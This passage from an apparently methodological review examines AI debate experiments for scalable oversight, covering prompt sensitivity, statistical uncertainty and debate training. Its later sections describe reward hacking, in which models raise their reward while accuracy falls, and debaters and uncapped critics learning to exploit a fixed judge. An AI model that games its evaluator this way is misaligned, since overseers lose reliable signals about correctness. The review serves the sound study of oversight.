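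The researchers became suspicious of these instructions when they read debates in which both debaters had correctly judged the solution but the judge then rejected it. The judge tended to invent a counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake. They reran the judge on the same transcripts with the simpler prompt, and did the same with a larger judge model.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points (95% interval) |
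|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 (4.5 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 (0.8 to 5.8) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 (−0.5 to 4.4) |

*Scores are macro-F1, and gains are macro-F1 multiplied by 100. The debaters are Qwen3.5-122B throughout.*

With the smaller judge, the simpler prompt cut debate's gain over consultancy from 14.0 points to 7.3. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the drop, since its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 11 points even if the two gains are treated as independent. Debate scores barely moved, but consultancy scores rose by 8.2 points, so about half of the original gain came from instructions that made the judge worse at assessing a solution without a critic.

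Elasky and colleagues report both figures in their main results and treat 7.3 as the more robust estimate. That is fair to readers, but 7.3 is only the lower of two numbers, and a third prompt might produce 4 or 10. They didn't try the simpler prompt on the two logic pairings, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points there each depend on a single judge prompt.

The simpler prompt isn't better for every judge. With gpt-oss-20B it lowered the debate score by 5.5 points and the consultancy score by 2.4, so debate's gain over consultancy went from +1.4 to −1.6, neither of them significant. Part of the drop was a formatting problem. The share of debate verdicts that the software could read fell from over 99% to 87%, apparently because the deleted instructions had also helped this model format its answers.

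### Why other changes made little difference

Kenton and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They cut the debate from three rounds to one, stopped selecting the best of four drafts, and let one debater reply to the other within a round instead of having both write at the same time. They also gave the judge six worked examples and asked it to reason step by step before answering. None of these changes clearly improved accuracy, and step-by-step reasoning sometimes reduced it. They suspect that weak judges who reason for themselves pay less attention to the debaters' better reasoning.

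The two findings are compatible, mainly because the two teams changed different things. Kenton and colleagues mostly changed the format of the debate or the help available to the judge. Elasky and colleagues changed how sceptical the judge should be and what counted as proof, which directly affects how often the judge approves a solution.

The measured effect of a prompt also depends on which conditions a researcher compares. In the Qwen experiment, changing the prompt moved the debate score by only 1.4 points but halved debate's advantage over consultancy. A researcher who had tested debate alone would have concluded that the prompt hardly mattered.

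Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Khan and colleagues found that up to four worked examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge by about 6 points, while adding examples made GPT-3.5 less accurate. The experiments by Kenton and colleagues were too small to rule out changes of a few points.

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks in that study, which suggests that the result holds across tasks. But all nine used versions of the prompts from Khan and colleagues, so there is little evidence that it holds across prompts. If that wording favours debate, it could have contributed to every win.

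### What the error bar leaves out

The interval of 10.5 to 17.8 points for the original Qwen prompt describes how much the gain might change with a different sample of problems, not with a different prompt. Someone who plans to use exactly that prompt can use the interval as it is, but most readers want to know how much debate helps with any reasonable prompt.

If gains vary between reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of τ, and the researchers average over *k* prompts on the same problems, the standard error of the average gain is approximately

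√(τ²/*k* + *s*²)

where *s* is the ordinary standard error from the sample of problems. The published interval implies that *s* is about 1.9 points. The two measured gains, 14.0 and 7.3, have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and removing a little for sampling noise gives a τ of roughly 4.5.

| Design | Standard error | 95% interval extends either way |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, ignoring prompt variation | 1.9 points | 3.7 points |
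| One prompt | 4.9 points | 9.6 points |
| One prompt, ten times as many problems | 4.5 points | 8.9 points |
| Five prompts, same problems | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

Including prompt variation widens the interval around 14.0 to about 4 to 24 points, more than two and a half times the published width. Adding problems barely narrows it, because every problem shares the same prompt. The same difficulty arises when many people judge the same few questions.

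These figures illustrate the problem but can't be used to correct the paper's results. Two prompts are far too few to estimate τ, which could plausibly be 2 points or 20. It also differs between judges, since the gain for the larger Qwen judge changed by only 1.4 points. And researchers usually publish the prompt they have worked on longest, rather than one drawn at random.

### Choices made after seeing the data

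Researchers also must choose the number of rounds, the length of the arguments, the judge and which items to exclude. Each decision usually has several defensible options. Five decisions with two options each produce 32 versions of the analysis. If debate had no effect and the 32 results were independent, the chance of at least one result being significant at the 5% level would be 81%. The real figure would be lower because the versions share data, but still well above 5%. A correction for multiple comparisons solves this only if the researchers count every version they could have reported.

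A choice is less worrying when it works against the hypothesis. Khan and colleagues used three rounds so that debaters would have time to criticise each other and respond. Their model judges did best in debates of one or two rounds, and consultancy improved as rounds were added, so a shorter format would probably have made debate's advantage look larger.

The word limits in the study by Kenton and colleagues favoured debate. Debaters and consultants had the same limit of 150 words a turn, so over three rounds the judge could read 900 words of argument in a debate but only 450 from a consultant. Khan and colleagues had removed this imbalance. On the tasks with hidden text, the extra words leave room for more quotations, which could explain some of debate's advantage over consultancy.

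The choice of judge also leaves room for interpretation. Kenton and colleagues may be right to discount Gemma 7B as too weak a judge, but that is easier to say once the results are known. They could have excluded Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge in advance, since it was the same model as the debaters.

Elasky and colleagues report running one more judge replacement, on their weaker Qwen pairing, but they left out the numbers because the new judge kept getting stuck repeating itself. The reason is plausible, but readers can't see whether the result favoured debate. Their exclusion of 24 of 1,000 programming problems because of timeouts is a smaller concern. They compared protocols only on problems valid in all of them. Even if consultancy had been right and debate wrong on all 24, debate's gain in accuracy would have been only about 2.4 points lower.

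Their choice of tasks is harder to assess. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark that they later corrected, judges approved 90% of wrong solutions after a debate and 30% when they saw only the proposed solution. The researchers traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and an automated review then flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. The five main comparisons use other tasks. The faults are evidently real, since the review also found nine of ten faults that users had already reported publicly. But researchers are more likely to check an answer key after a disappointing result than after a good one, and if they correct tasks only after disappointing results, the published results will be biased in favour of debate.

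### One pair left out

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a cooperative method in which two expert models try to find the point on which their disagreement depends, and either can adopt the other's answer. The experiments used two pairs of experts, two weak judges and three sets of expert-level questions, keeping only questions on which the experts disagreed and exactly one of them was right. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with the cooperative method. With debate, they were right 49.2% of the time, about what they would score by picking one expert's answer at random.

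The cooperative method's advantage was 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, and 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Jiang and colleagues then added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and tested whether the advantage depends on the judge's ability. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as experts, the cooperative method was 6.3 points better for the weakest judges but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues left GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking out of this analysis because that pair "showed no significant variation in judge ability".

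The published scores for the two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, fit that explanation. On the questions for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the judges had identical unaided accuracy on two of the three question sets and differed by 2 questions out of 80 on the third. But the same rule might also have excluded the other pair. On that pair's questions, the judges differed by 1.6, 3.9 and 9.1 points, and none of these differences is significant in a simple test that treats the scores as independent. Most of the variation may come from GPT-4, whose unaided scores are not in the main results table.

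The excluded pair is informative because the judges were equally able. On one question set, both were right 22.8% of the time without help, yet the cooperative method beat debate by 8.0 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 27.5 with Gemma-3-4B. Unless that difference is noise, something other than unaided accuracy must explain most of it. Including the pair would have strengthened the claim that cooperation helps weak judges and weakened the claim that a judge's unaided ability predicts how much cooperation helps. Jiang and colleagues publish the pair's scores in their main table, but their conclusion about judge strength depends on which pair they analysed.

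### Deciding in advance

*Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and main analysis before collecting the data. It appears to be rare in debate research. Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues don't mention preregistering their studies, and Elasky and colleagues describe their groups of tests as exploratory.

Carro and colleagues claim that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions. A registered plan would have required them to define transfer before anyone saw the results. If they had defined it as a significant rise, the claim would have failed. If they had defined it as accuracy within a few points of the result on the debated question, the study would have needed far more people.

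Preregistration allows pilot work. Khan and colleagues could have made the same seven rounds of changes and then registered the prompts, the number of judgments and the statistical test for the final experiment.

Researchers should also test several prompts in every condition and put equal effort into tuning each one. Testing judge prompts takes little compute, because the debates don't have to be run again. With five prompts, two protocols and 976 problems, the Qwen comparison would need 9,760 verdicts. Changing the debaters' prompts takes more compute, since it requires new debates.

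If the researchers want to use the best prompt for each condition, they should choose it on one set of questions and measure accuracy on another. Khan and colleagues did this for their debaters, measuring persuasiveness on 291 questions and then judge accuracy on 400 others. Separate questions prevent a prompt from fitting the quirks of one sample, but they wouldn't have revealed the problem with the original Qwen prompt, which held consultancy back on programming problems in general.

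Published transcripts let other people check prompt and analysis choices. Elasky and colleagues released their prompts, the output of every round and the scripts that produce their tables, so anyone can try another judge prompt on the same debates. For experiments with assigned answers, readers could also count the debates in which a debater concedes and recalculate accuracy without those debates. They should report accuracy both with and without them, because debaters probably concede most often on easy questions, so removing those debates leaves a harder set.

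## Experiments that train the debaters

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but the experiments described so far only prompted existing models and sometimes selected the best of their drafts. Selection can only pick from arguments a model already writes, while training rewards the model for winning and can gradually teach it arguments it would almost never have written before. The model should learn to defend true answers well if the truth is easier to defend, as the proposal assumes, but it may instead learn to exploit any weaknesses in the judge.

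### Training on hidden stories

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt at Anthropic in the hidden-passage setting. Radhakrishnan trained versions of Claude 2 to write one argument for each of two answers, without seeing the opponent's argument. The more strongly the judge preferred an answer, the more the training rewarded the argument for it and penalised the other. The judge was trained in parallel on the correct answers to 1,586 questions. On 500 other questions, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

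This gain of 4.6 points shows that a judge can learn to read debates better. It can't be credited to the debaters, because each figure averages over the same mixture of stronger and weaker debaters and only the judge changes. Radhakrishnan found no strong effect when comparing accuracy across debaters of different strength.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training the debaters. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to imitate existing debate transcripts, then had it debate copies of itself. The model wrote two versions of each speech and learned to prefer the one that made the judge more confident in its side. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, stayed fixed.

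The model's win rate against versions of itself saved at other stages of training, called checkpoints, rose from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 points on 433 test questions (*p* < 10⁻⁶), although the training never rewarded accuracy. Judge accuracy averaged 77% over all checkpoints. When the researchers let the model pick a side before self-play, it chose the correct answer only 66% of the time. Judges therefore did better with debate than they would have by trusting the model's choice, although nobody had trained the model to answer questions.

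### What the opponent adds

Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger versions of consultancy to find out why debate helped. *Ensembled consultancy* averages the judge's verdicts on two separate consultants, one arguing for each answer. *Double consultancy* shows the judge both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees the other's. Accuracy was 68% with ordinary consultancy, 72% with ensembled consultancy, 75% with double consultancy and 77% with debate. Most of debate's 9-point advantage over ordinary consultancy therefore comes from showing the judge a case for each answer.

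In a preliminary report on one-turn debates, the same New York University team had found no significant difference between debate and double consultancy (*p* = 0.38). Accuracy also rose with the models' skill by nearly the same amount in both, so the rise under debate was not clear evidence that debate's distinctive features helped. The team suggested that debate training might show a benefit only in longer debates or with more capable models.

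The final paper concluded instead that accuracy rises with the skill of debaters but not of consultants. The difference may be because the preliminary report compared different base models and numbers of drafts, while the final paper compared stages of training. A stronger base model probably writes more useful arguments in any format, whereas training optimises a model for one particular reward.

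One significant trend and one non-significant trend are only weak evidence of a difference. Judges were as accurate after one turn of debate as after two. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation affected the verdicts. They suggest that competition during training discourages dubious tactics, which look worse beside a well-supported opposing speech.

Their best evidence for this comes from one-turn debates, where debate and double consultancy are identical at test time and only the training differs. From halfway through training, judges were more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, although the difference from the final consultancy checkpoint was not significant. But this compares one trained debater with one trained consultant, and training another pair might have given a different result.

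### Training on mathematics

In two experiments from 2026, the debaters have no assigned answers. A proposer solves a maths problem, a critic responds to the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the final answer is correct. The main outcome is the share of problems that the proposer solves, not judge accuracy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about one of the experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only the proposer's first answer matters after training. The critic is there to make the training signal more accurate.

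One team trained the open model Qwen3-30B on problems from the MATH benchmark, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy after debate training was between its accuracy after training on the judge's verdicts alone and after training on the correct answers. With a stronger judge, the three methods were hard to tell apart. The team ran each method only once and put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic.

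*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used harder problems and a stronger proposer, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge supplies the reward and there is no critic. The baseline's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring. With debate, accuracy rose more slowly, reached a slightly higher peak and stayed near it.

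| Study | Task | Judge | Compared with | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan | Hidden stories | Claude 2, trained in parallel | Judge without arguments | One joint run | Judge accuracy up 4.6 points, no strong effect of debater strength |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Hidden stories | GPT-4-Turbo, trained beforehand | Three forms of consultancy | One main run per method, plus one-turn versions | Judge accuracy up 4 points |
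| The MATH experiment | Competition maths | Llama 3.1 8B | No critic; training on correct answers | One per method | Proposer more accurate than without a critic |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Harder competition maths | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | No critic; training on correct answers | Four with debate, three without a critic, one on correct answers | Peak accuracy 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic |

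In a smaller, unsuccessful study, *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model on QuALITY. One copy broke claims into smaller claims, and the other estimated the probability that each was true. The models settled into uninformative or exploitative strategies. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the strategies that training can find, but the model may just be too small to debate this way.

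### One training run is one observation

Training depends partly on chance, such as the order of the examples and what the model happens to write. Researchers can measure how much results vary by repeating a run with a different *seed*, the number that sets these random choices. Suppose final accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers train one model by each of two methods, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, from this source alone. Using more test questions would measure those two models more precisely but would not reduce this uncertainty about the methods.

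The very small *p*-value in Arnesen and colleagues doesn't show that a second training run would produce the same rise in judge accuracy, because checkpoints from one run are all affected by the same chance events in training. The *p*-value presumably combines judgments from many checkpoints, since a 4-point difference between two checkpoints with 433 independent judgments each would give a *p* of about 0.16. The results for the separately trained one-turn debaters are more reassuring, because judge accuracy rose with their skill too.

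Kenton and colleagues trained more models, but they pooled the answers from all runs of each method before calculating a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because answers to the same problem are correlated. If the correlation doubled the variance, the probability would still be about 98%. Variation between runs is a more serious problem. If each run counts as one observation, there are only four debate runs and three baseline runs, and a 2.1-point gain is significant only if the standard deviation between runs is below about 1.1 points.

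The debate runs also differed in the critic's word limit or prompt. This makes the result less dependent on one setting but mixes the effects of the settings with random variation between runs. Kenton and colleagues say that results varied about as much across the debate runs as across the baseline seeds, which supports pooling the debate runs.

They also estimate that debate recovered 45% of the gap between the baseline's peak and the 77.3% reached by training on correct answers. The 77.3% figure comes from a single run. If the true average across runs were one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it were one point lower, 57%.

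The way they measured the peaks may also favour debate. They picked each run's best stretch of training and reported accuracy from the same data, so stretches that scored high by chance were more likely to be chosen. Debate stays near its peak for longer, so it has more stretches that could score high by chance. The published intervals imply about 1,600 answers per debate run in these stretches and 3,200 per baseline run. If a debate run had ten equally good stretches to choose from and a baseline run had three, selection would add about 1.6 points to debate and 0.7 to the baseline, assuming independent errors. The difference of about 0.9 points would account for almost half of the gain. Measuring accuracy on separate problems would avoid this bias.

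The evidence that debate delays or prevents the later decline is stronger. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that training without a critic led to reward hacking in every set-up they tried. When the judge was weakened, debate also held up better than training without a critic, and it did better still when the proposer could reply to the critic.

Slower learning could partly explain why reward hacking started later in the debate runs. These runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The delay might therefore have occurred even if the critic had contributed nothing. However, the debate runs passed the baseline's peak, so slower learning alone doesn't explain the results. A baseline with the same learning rate and the same number of updates to the proposer would show how much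 the critic matters.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, critics that didn't train alongside the proposer did not improve on the baseline. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by repeatedly sampling solutions and critiques and keeping those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, so they could have missed a small benefit.

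### When the judge is part of the training

Arnesen and colleagues had good reason to train their judge before the debaters, because the original GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy to beat. They trained it on 1,611 debate and consultancy transcripts, labelled with human judges' verdicts. They also removed test questions that shared a story with debates used in training.

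The trained judge accepted only 36% of the first consultants' answers, perhaps because their speeches were unlike those in its training transcripts. The same mismatch could have lowered its accuracy with the first debaters. Some of the 4-point rise might then come from debaters writing in a style the judge could judge more accurately, and might not appear with a judge trained differently.

Debaters can also learn to exploit a fixed judge. Suppose a proposer is right with probability *a*, and the judge approves correct answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*. Then

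approval rate = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Suppose 72% of answers are correct, and the judge approves 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The judge then approves 73% of all answers. If training raises the approval rate for wrong answers to 60% while accuracy falls to 68%, overall approval rises to 80%. A higher win rate therefore doesn't show that the answers are better. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that training a model on its own verdicts fails for a similar reason, since those verdicts don't reliably track whether answers are correct.

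A critic can exploit the judge too. In the MATH experiment, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, though the proposer kept improving. When Kenton and colleagues let critics write at any length, the critics soon won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. They then capped critiques at 50 to 150 words, depending on the run. They think critics will exploit the judge by default without such restrictions, so their positive result applies to a form of debate already adjusted to prevent this failure.

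### Reporting a training experiment

Researchers should repeat each method with several seeds and calculate the interval from one score per run. The next table shows how the number of runs affects the precision of a comparison between two methods when the standard deviation of scores between runs is 1 point.

| Runs per method | 95% interval for the difference extends either way |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 points |
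| 3 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points |

These widths account for estimating the standard deviation from the runs themselves, which is why two runs are so uninformative. With one run per method, no interval across runs can be calculated. A gain of 2.1 points with five runs per method would have an interval of about 0.6 to 3.6. Five runs are affordable for small models but much less so for large ones. Each run in the MATH experiment, which used a small model, cost roughly $250 by the team's estimate.

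When the judge is trained too, researchers should test the debaters from before and after training with both the old and the new judge. Comparing the four results separates the effect of better arguments from that of better judging. Researchers should also report accuracy with a judge that had no part in the training, because debaters may become tailored to the judge they trained with, just as arguments selected for a judge may be tailored to it.

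Arnesen and colleagues partly addressed this by showing their transcripts to an untrained GPT-4o. The two judges' win rates for the different checkpoints correlated at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the debaters learned more generally persuasive arguments, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o became more accurate. Researchers would need to test that by comparing its accuracy before and after the debaters' training, in several runs.
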